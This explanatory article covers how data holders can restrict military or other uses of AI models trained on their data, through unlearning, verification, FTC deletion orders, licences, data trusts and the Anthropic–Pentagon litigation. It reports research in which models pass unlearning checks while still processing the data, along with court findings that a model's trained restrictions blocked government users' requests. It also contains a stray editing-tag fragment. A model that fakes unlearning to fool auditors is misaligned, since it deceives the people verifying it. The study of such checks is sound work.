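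Sharding can also make the model less accurate, because each small model is trained on so little data. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a loss of less than 2 percentage points on two simple tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photograph, the loss was 19.45 points, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five highest-ranked labels. Starting every shard from a model already trained on public data reduced the loss to under 1 point in a test with 10 shards and a different image collection. But the public data is then outside the shards, and the developer can't remove anything from it without a lot of computation.

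According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee of exact removal also holds only if people decide what to withdraw without regard to the models the developer has published. A photographer who withdraws her pictures because of what the finished model can do doesn't meet that condition. The paper extends the guarantee to such requests by choosing the shards independently of one another and adding further protections.

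### Removing influence and suppressing outputs

Methods like SISA have to be in place before training, so they can't help with models already trained in the usual way. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example. They add that the goal of most "unlearning" for generative models has shifted from removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, to suppression, which makes a model less likely to produce certain outputs. A developer can suppress outputs by training the model further or by putting a filter around it.

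Leaving pictures out of the training data does not guarantee that a model can't draw what they show. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because people had shared their own photographs of the character. Conversely, a filter that blocks Mickey Mouse does not remove the training pictures' influence from the weights, and the filter itself has to contain enough information about the character to recognise it.

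Removal comes close to what a patient wants if she regrets sharing her recordings at all. Bogen and colleagues say that it may be enough for some deletion requests, and that suppression may be irrelevant when the complaint is a lack of consent. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as her data. If a person asks a developer to remove pictures of her, it is unclear whether the request includes family photographs or street scenes in which she appears in the background.

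A use ban differs from removal and suppression because it restricts what people do with a model. The photographer agreed to civilian uses and objects to military customers. Removal withdraws her pictures from the traffic researchers she was happy to help and leaves the contractor with a working model. Suppression leaves her pictures' influence in place and restricts outputs by their content, though an army and a traffic department may want exactly the same output. Bogen and colleagues point out more generally that harmless outputs can serve harmful ends, and that no unlearning method controls what people do with them.

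A developer could instead try to suppress the military ability, for example by making the model bad at recognising tanks. This fits the ban's purpose better than deleting a few thousand pictures. But the developer would have to decide which abilities are military, and an army also needs to recognise trucks, bridges and runways. Suppression is also easy to undo once someone else has the weights. A contractor can leave out the filter, and Bogen and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless material restored dangerous knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.

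### What a perfectly unlearned model can still do

Even flawless removal would usually do little to enforce a use ban, because a model trained on millions of items hardly depends on any one contributor. Suppose that the photographer supplied 10,000 of 100 million pictures, and that the model's error rate falls with the square root of the number of pictures. If the model originally mislabels 10% of vehicles, then without her work it mislabels

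10% × 1/√0.9999 ≈ 10.0005%

which is one extra mistake in 200,000 vehicles. The square-root rule is only an illustration, and large models often improve more slowly than that as data is added, in which case her absence would matter even less. The contractor would not notice the difference, and the drone would fly as before.

Many photographers acting together would have more effect, but perhaps less than they hoped. Under the same rule, removing half the pictures raises the error rate from 10% to about 14%. That might make the model uncompetitive, but it would still work.

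An experiment on much smaller models shows the same pattern. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, and applied several unlearning methods to a tenth of the training pictures. When they had chosen that tenth at random, the model typically still labelled about 59% of the "forgotten" pictures correctly, compared with about 54% of test pictures it had never seen. Perfect unlearning would probably leave a score near 54%, since the forgotten pictures would then be like any other new ones, so some of the 5-point difference may be memory that the methods failed to erase.

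By contrast, when the forgotten pictures came mostly from categories that the remaining data didn't cover, two of the methods left the model labelling only about 3% of them correctly. A data holder's leverage therefore depends on whether the model can learn the same thing from other people's data.

Some data holders control most of the data a model needs for a particular skill. A hospital might own most of the recordings used to train a depression detector, and few organisations besides Ukraine's defence ministry have large numbers of labelled thermal images of Shahed drones. Most of FlexOlmo's mathematical ability came from one dataset. Unlearning such data can come close to blocking a use the holder has banned, but it also ends the permitted uses that rely on the same skill. The block lasts only until the developer finds a substitute for the data.

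### What a data holder can check

If the developer says it has unlearned her pictures, the photographer will want evidence. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the available checks and divides them into behavioural checks, which examine a model's answers, for instance with membership inference, and parametric checks, which examine its weights or quantities derived from them. An outsider can normally run only behavioural checks, because most commercial models are hosted services that reveal only their answers.

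Xue and colleagues found no agreed standard for checking whether data has been removed. A model can pass one check and fail another, so a developer can publish only the favourable result. Tests on single items also do barely better than guessing on large models, so if a test finds no trace of a small contributor's picture after unlearning, it might have found none before.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built a more demanding audit, which tests unlearning methods rather than individual promises. Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, stated as a number *ε*. Apart from a small allowance for rare failures, the guarantee means that the probability of any test result can differ by at most a factor of *e*^*ε* between the unlearned model and one that never trained on the data. At *ε* = 0 the two models are indistinguishable, and at *ε* = 0.1 the probabilities can differ by about 10%.

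The auditor repeatedly trains a model, secretly picks some of the data for unlearning, and then tries to guess from the finished model which data that was. The better the guesses, the larger *ε* must be. These are the results for CIFAR-100 when the forgotten pictures were a random selection:

| Unlearning method | Mathematical guarantee | *ε* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise while limiting the size of the weights | Yes | about 0 |
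| Making the model worse on the forgotten pictures, then retraining on the rest | No | 79.5 |
| Continuing to train on the remaining pictures | No | 81.5 |
| Estimating and reversing the pictures' effect on the weights | Only for simpler kinds of model | 142.5 |

An *ε* of 80 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10³⁴, so it provides no meaningful guarantee. The proof for the last method assumes a mathematical property that neural networks lack, so a developer could cite it in good faith and still leave strong traces of the data in the model.

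A good audit result is less informative than a bad one. The audit found almost no leakage from the first method even when its settings guaranteed only that *ε* was below 100,000, a limit that permits practically any leak. The method may work far better than its guarantee, or the audit may be too weak to detect what remains. One of the methods without a guarantee also got a near-perfect result on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The audit requires dozens of rounds of training and unlearning, with access to the developer's procedures, so the photographer could not run it herself.

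*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed that a model can answer as if it had never learned the data while still processing that data internally as before. In the experiments, such models passed output-based checks about 97% of the time. This undermines the only kind of check most data holders can perform.

One proposed check compares a model's internal activity before and after the removal, both on the items it was meant to forget and on similar items that the developer kept. The check was right in roughly 95% to 99% of trials and rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models. It doesn't require the weights or the training records, but someone has to run both versions on a system that exposes their internal activity, and the check assumes that the system reports this activity faithfully. A regulator could demand such access, and a large data holder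 might negotiate it in advance.

Zero-knowledge proofs confirm a calculation without revealing its inputs, so removal can be checked without judging the model by its behaviour. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' *zkUnlearner* (2025), the developer publishes codes that tie it to one dataset and one model. The photographer privately tells the developer which items to remove. The developer retrains the model without them, publishes a code for the new model, and proves that it came from the old dataset minus those items. The method can also remove part of an item, such as the pixels that show a passer-by's face.

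The proof covers only the items she names. If another contributor supplied a near-copy of her picture, that copy still influences the model, and she has no way of knowing what others contributed. Wang and colleagues add a proof that flags items with a suspiciously similar effect on training, but someone still has to decide what to do about them. Their approach also requires the developer to retrain the model and prove every step, which is very slow for large models. The proof applies only to the new model, so a contractor with a copy of the old one can keep using that copy.

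### Orders to delete a whole model

Deleting the entire model avoids most of these problems. Nobody has to trace one contributor's influence or measure how much of it remains, and every use of the model ends, including the banned one. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required model deletion in several cases.

An early FTC deletion order was issued in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that gathered information through a Facebook app. It covered algorithms derived from the data as well as the data itself, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. In 2021, the FTC imposed a deletion requirement on Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and, the FTC alleged, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent.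 Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called the requirement an "important course correction", according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. Earlier settlements had fined Google $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but let them keep what they had built with the data.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum required the company to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from its app's users. This is broad enough to cover a model trained on millions of faces if only one was a user's, and arguably a later model that started from an earlier one's weights. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could then demand records and interview staff. The order relies on the threat of punishment rather than a technical test, but a company risks far more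 by making a false sworn statement than by sending a photographer a misleading letter.

In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. It also paid a $1.5 million penalty.

These cases all depended on a public agency deciding to act. A photographer can complain to the FTC but can't obtain such an order herself, and the FTC can act only against deceptive or unfair practices. Niantic's broad terms for the Pokémon Go scans would make deception harder to show. Data protection authorities in Europe have a similar power. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to delete a whole model because one person wants her data erased, since the model also depends on thousands of other people's data.

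Deletion also removes an existing product without banning the company from building another for the same use. The order against Everalbum allowed it to train new facial recognition models on its users' pictures if it first disclosed every purpose and obtained their express consent. It could also use lawfully obtained pictures from elsewhere. The order did not restrict which customers the company could serve.

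### Copies that have already left

The FTC's order against Everalbum had no clause requiring the company to recall models from its customers. It bound the company, its successors, its staff and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them who had received notice of the order. It probably wouldn't bind a customer that had bought a copy earlier and ran it independently. The order also let Everalbum keep a model if a government agency requested it or the law required it. The clause mentions pending litigation, so the FTC probably had evidence for investigations in mind, but the wording isn't limited to such evidence.

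The 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, went further. According to the FTC, Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The company agreed to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC's Rite Aid settlement* explains that Rite Aid had to identify and inform those recipients. This at least requires someone to trace the copies. But the FTC's order is against Rite Aid, not the recipients, so a recipient with no contractual duty to follow Rite Aid's instruction could refuse.

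A 2026 case resembles the photographer's more closely, because one company made promises to the people in the pictures and another trained the models. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about 3 million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC's March 2026 settlement with OkCupid and its owner bars them from misrepresenting how they handle personal data (Biometric Update, *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*). It did not require Clarifai to delete anything (Riverfront Times, *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*).

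Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April and also answered to Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). By then it had held the photos for about 12 years. In 2019 its founder had told the New York Times that it would sell facial recognition to foreign governments, militaries and police forces in the right circumstances. If a customer had already received a copy of those models, Clarifai's deletion would not have stopped the customer from using it.

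## Agreements with the company that runs the model

Clarifai could delete its models because it still had them. When a data holder signs a contract with a company that still has its models, the company is both bound by its promise and able to keep it. Suppose the photographer licenses her aerial pictures to a developer that hosts its own vehicle-recognition model. The developer knows who pays for each account, so if an arms manufacturer signs up, the developer can close that account the same day.

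If the developer has published the weights, a data holder's contract with the developer is much less useful to her, because the developer can't switch off copies on other people's machines. The contract should therefore specify whether the developer may release the weights, either to the public or privately to one customer.

Even a company that hosts the model can't tell from a picture of a truck why someone wants it labelled. If another company builds the service into its own product, the developer may see only that company's account, not the people who use the product.

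### Terms that use the operator's control

The photographer can list the uses she forbids or the uses she permits. A list of permitted uses, such as traffic research and mapping, protects her better because it also excludes uses that nobody thought of when signing. The developer of a general-purpose model could hardly accept such a list, so a ban on named uses may be the most she can get.

She also needs the developer to promise to act. Niantic Spatial's terms let it suspend a customer, but that right does not oblige it to do so. Her contract could require the developer to put the military ban in every customer's terms, ask new business customers what they intend to do with the model, make resellers disclose their own customers, and suspend an account within a fixed number of days after learning of a breach.

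An audit right lets her check whether the developer has kept its promises. The useful records show which models trained on her pictures, who the customers are and what they have agreed to. The developer will object that its customers' names and requests are confidential, but an independent auditor could read the records and tell her only whether the developer complied. The contract also has to settle who pays for the audit, which could easily cost more than a small licence earns.

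### Fastcase v. Alexi

A lawsuit in Washington, D.C., shows that a field-of-use clause can be hard to apply to a product that keeps changing. In December 2021 the legal research company Fastcase licensed its database of US court decisions to Alexi, a Toronto company that sold written research memos to lawyers. According to LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High Stakes Fight* (2026), the licence allowed "internal research purposes" and prohibited use "for commercial purposes" or for any purpose "competitive with Fastcase". It also barred Alexi from publishing or distributing the data.

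Alexi later launched a subscription service in which customers ask an AI system questions, get immediate answers and can open the full text of the cases cited. Fastcase sued in November 2025. Nobody owns copyright in the court decisions, so Fastcase relies on the contract, along with trade secret and trademark claims, according to the law firm Proskauer (2025).

Fastcase and Alexi mainly disagree over what "internal" means. Fastcase argues that Alexi's customers now direct the research themselves, and that automating it does not make it internal. Alexi replies that only its own software searches the database, on its own systems, and that customers of the old service also typed in questions and got written analysis back. It adds that Fastcase knew it was dealing with a business that sold AI-written memos, and that if "commercial purposes" covered every paid product, Alexi could never have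 used the data it was paying for.

That last argument seems strong. Alexi's position on competition looks weaker, since a lawyer could presumably use either company's service to find the law on a question. Alexi answers that it sells analysis while Fastcase sells searchable access to legal texts, and that Fastcase has not shown that it lost any subscribers.

A ban on military use could run into the same problem if the developer that signed with the photographer sold maps at the time but sells navigation software to an air force five years later. Proskauer advises parties to name specific activities, such as fine-tuning and retrieval, and specific objects, such as weights and derived data. It also advises them to state whether the licence covers technologies not yet invented.

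Fastcase's years of silence may also count against it. In its *Memo in Support of TRO* (2025), Alexi says Fastcase knew that Alexi was using the data to develop generative AI and worked with it for almost four years. A court could treat this tolerance as evidence of what the parties meant, or as a waiver. A data holder who learns of a doubtful use should therefore object promptly and in writing.

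Fastcase had little trouble finding evidence, because Alexi sells its product openly. Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database* reports that Fastcase also cites an Alexi director's statement that the company's model was trained on over 30 million question-and-answer pairs "derived from caselaw". A supplier of targeting software is unlikely to be as open about its product or its training data.

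Under the licence, either side could end the deal over the other's breach only after giving 30 days' written notice and a chance to fix the problem. Fastcase's parent company, vLex, sent a notice on 27 October 2025, which Alexi calls too vague to count. On 3 December, Fastcase stopped the daily updates. Alexi asked for an emergency order to restore them, but Judge Richard Leon refused on 18 December, finding the claimed harm "too speculative", so Fastcase could withhold new data without first winning its case.

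Fastcase wants the court to order the destruction of trained data and model weights, according to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*. None of the clauses that LawSites and Proskauer quote mentions a trained model. If the contract had required Alexi to delete trained models on termination, Fastcase could have asked the judge to enforce that requirement. Without such a clause, it has to persuade him that deletion is a fitting remedy for misused data.

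Leon scheduled a hearing for 8 July 2026 on whether either side should win the contract dispute without a trial. As of early December, there seems to be no published ruling. Alexi says that because of the lawsuit, customers have cancelled, a company interested in buying it has backed away, and it has laid off two-thirds of its staff (Canadian Lawyer's *Alexi claims Fastcase lawsuit is ‘sham litigation’ engineered by Clio*).

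Alexi alleges that the case is a pretext. It says the licence gave any company that acquired Alexi the option to buy Fastcase's entire archive of past decisions "with no restrictions". The legal software company Clio was then buying vLex, and Fastcase with it, for about $1 billion, and Alexi says Clio saw the option as a threat to the value of the purchase. Fastcase, vLex and Clio deny this and say that motive is irrelevant if Alexi broke the licence. Whoever is right, an option like this would let the developer's buyer avoid a use restriction. The photographer's contract should say that her ban binds any buyer of the company.

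### When the licence ends

Clio is also in court over how long a data licence lasts. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes a 2017 agreement between the legal AI start-up ROSS and Casemaker, a research company whose data Clio now owns. ROSS paid $900,000 for a perpetual licence to a database of court decisions and promised $50,000 a year for updates, in three-year terms that renewed automatically.

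ROSS closed its service in January 2021. In June 2026 it told Clio that it was restarting and wanted the updates again. ROSS says that the two companies paused the agreement in a friendly exchange of emails in 2021, and that it has kept renewing and now runs to 2029. Clio says that the emails were only about invoices, and in October it asked a federal court in Virginia to rule that it owes ROSS nothing new.

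Clio's suit does not challenge whatever rights ROSS still has in the decisions it received before it closed. Under a perpetual licence, the data holder can withhold only new material. That gives Clio considerable leverage because lawyers need recent cases, but it would give the photographer less, since a model can learn what a runway looks like from old pictures.

A licence with an end date doesn't help her much either if the date applies only to the pictures. The developer can delete the files on the last day and keep running the model. Her contract should set one period for training on the pictures and another for using the resulting models.

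Developers have good reason to resist the second period. If a developer had 1,000 suppliers on three-year licences that end on different days, a licence would expire nearly every day. If the developer had to retire the model each time, it could not offer customers a stable service.

A workable compromise is to let the existing model run until the developer would normally replace it, and to keep the data holder's pictures out of its successor's training data. The agreement must also forbid the developer to start the successor from the old model's weights, or the new model will retain what the old one learned. Replacing the model is fairly easy when the developer hosts it, because customers don't have to install anything.

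### Who can get such terms

A developer will accept a use ban if the data is worth more to it than the business it gives up. Write *A* for its yearly profit if it licenses the data and obeys the ban, *S* for its profit from permitted uses if it makes do with the best substitute, and *B* for its profit from the banned use. It should accept when

*A* > *S* + *B*

Suppose a picture agency licenses its very large aerial archive only to developers who agree not to sell the resulting model for military use. A model trained on the archive would be worth $20 million to a developer under this ban (*A*). A model trained on substitutes would be worth $16 million (*S*), plus $3 million from military sales. The developer accepts the ban, because $20 million is more than $19 million. If better substitutes raise *S* to $18 million, the total without the archive becomes $21 million and the developer refuses,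 although neither the archive nor the military market has changed.

For a photographer with 10,000 of the 100 million pictures, *A* and *S* are almost equal, so even one small military sale is worth more than her contribution. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) likewise say in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that individuals in general have "effectively no bargaining power".

Most individuals never negotiate terms. Pokémon Go players had to accept Niantic's standard terms or not scan. Someone who posts on a large website is in a similar position, because the website decides whether to license the posts and for what uses. The website can also afford to defend that decision in court. A federal judge in Manhattan has largely refused to dismiss Reddit's claims that the company SerpApi scraped its content to sell to the AI company Perplexity, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case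 Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Even if Reddit wins, the ruling won't help a user who objects to military AI unless Reddit objects to it too.

The agency's agreement may also achieve less than it appears to, because the developer can train one model with the archive for civilian customers and another without it for the army. The developer would then keep its promise without losing most of its military sales, though it would have to pay for a second training run.

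### Refusing before training

Data holders with little bargaining power individually could jointly withhold their data from a developer until it accepted a ban. The gap between *A* and *S* would then depend on their combined archives. They would have much more leverage before training, when the developer would have to do without the data or find a replacement. After training, the developer already has a working model, and the group can threaten only to withhold future material.

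A single powerful data holder can put pressure on a developer by refusing a licence and suing if it believes its material was used anyway. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, refused ROSS a licence, and ROSS hired an outside vendor to produce about 25,000 sets of legal questions and answers, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, alleging that ROSS had copied its editorial material. ROSS announced its closure that December, saying that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money.

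A federal appeals court ruled on the copying in September 2026, more than five years after ROSS's service went offline. It held that Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, are protected by copyright and that ROSS's use of the material was not fair (Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*).

The ruling is less useful to someone who objects to a model's purpose, because the court relied on ROSS's aim to compete directly with Westlaw and its use of the material for a very similar purpose. A drone's vehicle-recognition model doesn't compete with a photographer in that way. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges also stressed that the case was not about generative AI.

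A data holder's refusal to license is weaker when the developer can buy from another supplier. Thomson Reuters would not license Westlaw, but ROSS could buy the underlying court decisions from Casemaker. In a press release about its counterclaims (2026), Alexi calls Fastcase's database one of only three comprehensive collections of US case law. Three holders could conceivably agree on terms, but thousands of photographers would find that hard, and each one who refused would make it more profitable for the others to sell. An agreement among competitors not to supply a customer may also break competition law.

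A developer may not need data holders' permission to train on their data. In one of the 2025 rulings that accepted fair use for AI training, Judge Alsup distinguished between legitimately bought books and copies downloaded from pirate sites, according to Husch Blackwell's *Recent Decisions Clarify Fair Use Doctrine in AI Context*. On that reasoning, authors in the United States who jointly refuse to license their books can't stop a developer from buying them in a shop and training on them. Refusing to license works best for data that its holders have never released.

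### A public data trust

Chan and colleagues propose a national public data trust, a permanent body that would bargain on everyone's behalf. A data trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees manage data for other people and must act in their interests. This one would collect text and images from the internet, along with the ratings that paid workers give to models' answers, and license the collection to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money would support artists and others whose work supplies the data.

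The trust could attach conditions to how developers offer their models. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring audits and "structured access", such as a hosted service that limits how many requests each customer can make. Their concern is floods of low-quality AI content, but structured access would also keep the weights with a company that could enforce a ban on military use.

They would check compliance in three stages:

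1. The trust hides "digital signatures" in the data, which are unusual inputs paired with secret answers. A model that trained on the data should give those answers when the trust tests it.
2. To find out whether the developer also used other data, the trust checks weights saved during training, much as in Choi and colleagues' procedure.
3. The trust gives the company that supplies the developer's computers a checksum of the approved weights. The computer company refuses to run a model that doesn't match.

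Chan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in each stage. They do not know whether any signature can be hard to find, reliable and harmless to the model at once. A developer could also train the model on the trust's data to pick up the signatures, and then on its own data as well. If the developer runs the model on its own machines, the trust can send secret test questions and compare the answers with those of the approved model, but this requires a copy of the approved weights. The trust would depend on its audits to learn who uses the model.

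The larger difficulty is that developers can collect public web pages themselves. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping infeasible, partly because researchers and archives scrape too, so they look to regulation and positive incentives to bring developers to the trust. Without these, a developer that wanted military customers could decline the trust's licence. Chan and colleagues also concede that small teams would be hard to stop.

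Synthetic data, generated by models, is another substitute. Chan and colleagues cite research in which it provided a significant part of the benefit of human data in early training, and in which feedback from models improved on human feedback alone. They warn that the trust would lose bargaining power as synthetic data improves, and suggest setting up the trust early. Such data has become more important since their 2023 paper because the leading developers rely on reinforcement learning. It is a weaker substitute when a model has to learn facts about the world that no model has learned yet, such as what a new type of drone looks like on a thermal camera.

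A trust would give the public more say over models, but it would not necessarily give individuals more. Its trustees might license the photographer's pictures for military use because most people approved. Chan and colleagues consider a law that would transfer users' data from technology companies to the trust. Under such a law, a person who objected might have no way to refuse.

The trustees might also give in to the government. Chan and colleagues describe a government that wants to build a model for its intelligence services. The trust considers the privacy risks too high, but approves use of the data anyway because it depends on the government for money. Chan and colleagues suggest funding the trust from its own royalties and giving it independence like a central bank's.

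## When the user is a government or a military

A data holder who relies on a developer to refuse military customers depends on how much pressure the developer can withstand. Governments buy on a large scale, and they have legal powers that private customers lack. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense shows what happens when a developer holds out. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.)

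### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin explains that the agencies' terms had fewer restrictions than the commercial ones. The agencies' terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon worked under these terms without calling them a security risk, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. A military that wants a product may therefore accept a ban on some uses, at least for a while.

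Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon obeyed the ban. Once it had delivered the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not see the users' requests, alter the model or shut it down. Lin calls the terms "a purely contractual limit". In practice, Anthropic had little more control over those copies than the publisher of an open-weight model does.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for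 such weapons, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military business. Or he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to meet defence needs. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

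The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, although he expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. The government later conceded that one of them did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

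### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and the laws define the risk differently.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 supply chain security act |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage the product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
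| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the first definition. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the government had no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once the Pentagon had it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Claude cannot change after delivery, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

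The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The government was also discussing using Anthropic's newer Mythos model for sensitive work.

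The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the second law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Lin describes one such incident, in which a health agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

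The majority held that a supplier can create a supply chain risk without any hostile motive. It read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court.)

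Anthropic objected that it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber". Lin had treated the Pentagon's own testing as a safeguard against this problem. The two courts disagreed about how much a customer has to trust the company that will train its next model.

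The majority was also concerned that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use. The majority still thought the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and make operations fail.

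content's source material, if any, and none was added.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
On free speech, the majority accepted that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon had kept giving it work and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

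Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of the 2018 law. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

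She identifies a real difficulty with the majority's reading. Any supplier that can enforce a limit on its product can "deny" some function of it, so the law could cover ordinary licence terms that a department dislikes. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the older law has "an adversary", which suggests it wanted a wider rule.

Neither case is over. The government appealed Lin's preliminary order in April, and Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both rulings could face years of appeals. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not ruled on the request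 by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A data holder stands one step further away

Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but it could not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from penalties beyond losing the customer, but she called the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor. Even Anthropic's freedom to refuse is not fully secure, because Hegseth threatened to force the company to supply Claude. He did not carry out that threat, so no court has ruled on it.

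Refusal also had a limited effect on what the military could do. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. A developer's ban can keep its own model out of a weapon, but the military can still use AI in that weapon if a competitor will supply a similar model.

Suppose the ban had come from the photographer, whose licence forbade military use of any model trained on her pictures. She would have had no part in the negotiations. If the developer had given in, she could have sued it for breaking its promise, but she would have had no such claim against the Pentagon, which had promised her nothing. If the developer had held out, it would have suffered the consequences of upholding her ban. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

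That risk makes it harder to obtain a ban. In the earlier example of the picture agency, the developer accepted the ban because the restricted deal was worth $20 million to it, compared with $19 million for going without the archive and keeping military sales. If the developer now sees a one-in-five chance that refusing the military will lead to a designation that costs it $10 million in other business, its expected loss is $2 million. That reduces the value of the restricted deal to $18 million, so the developer turns it down. The government does not have to punish many companies for the others to make this calculation.

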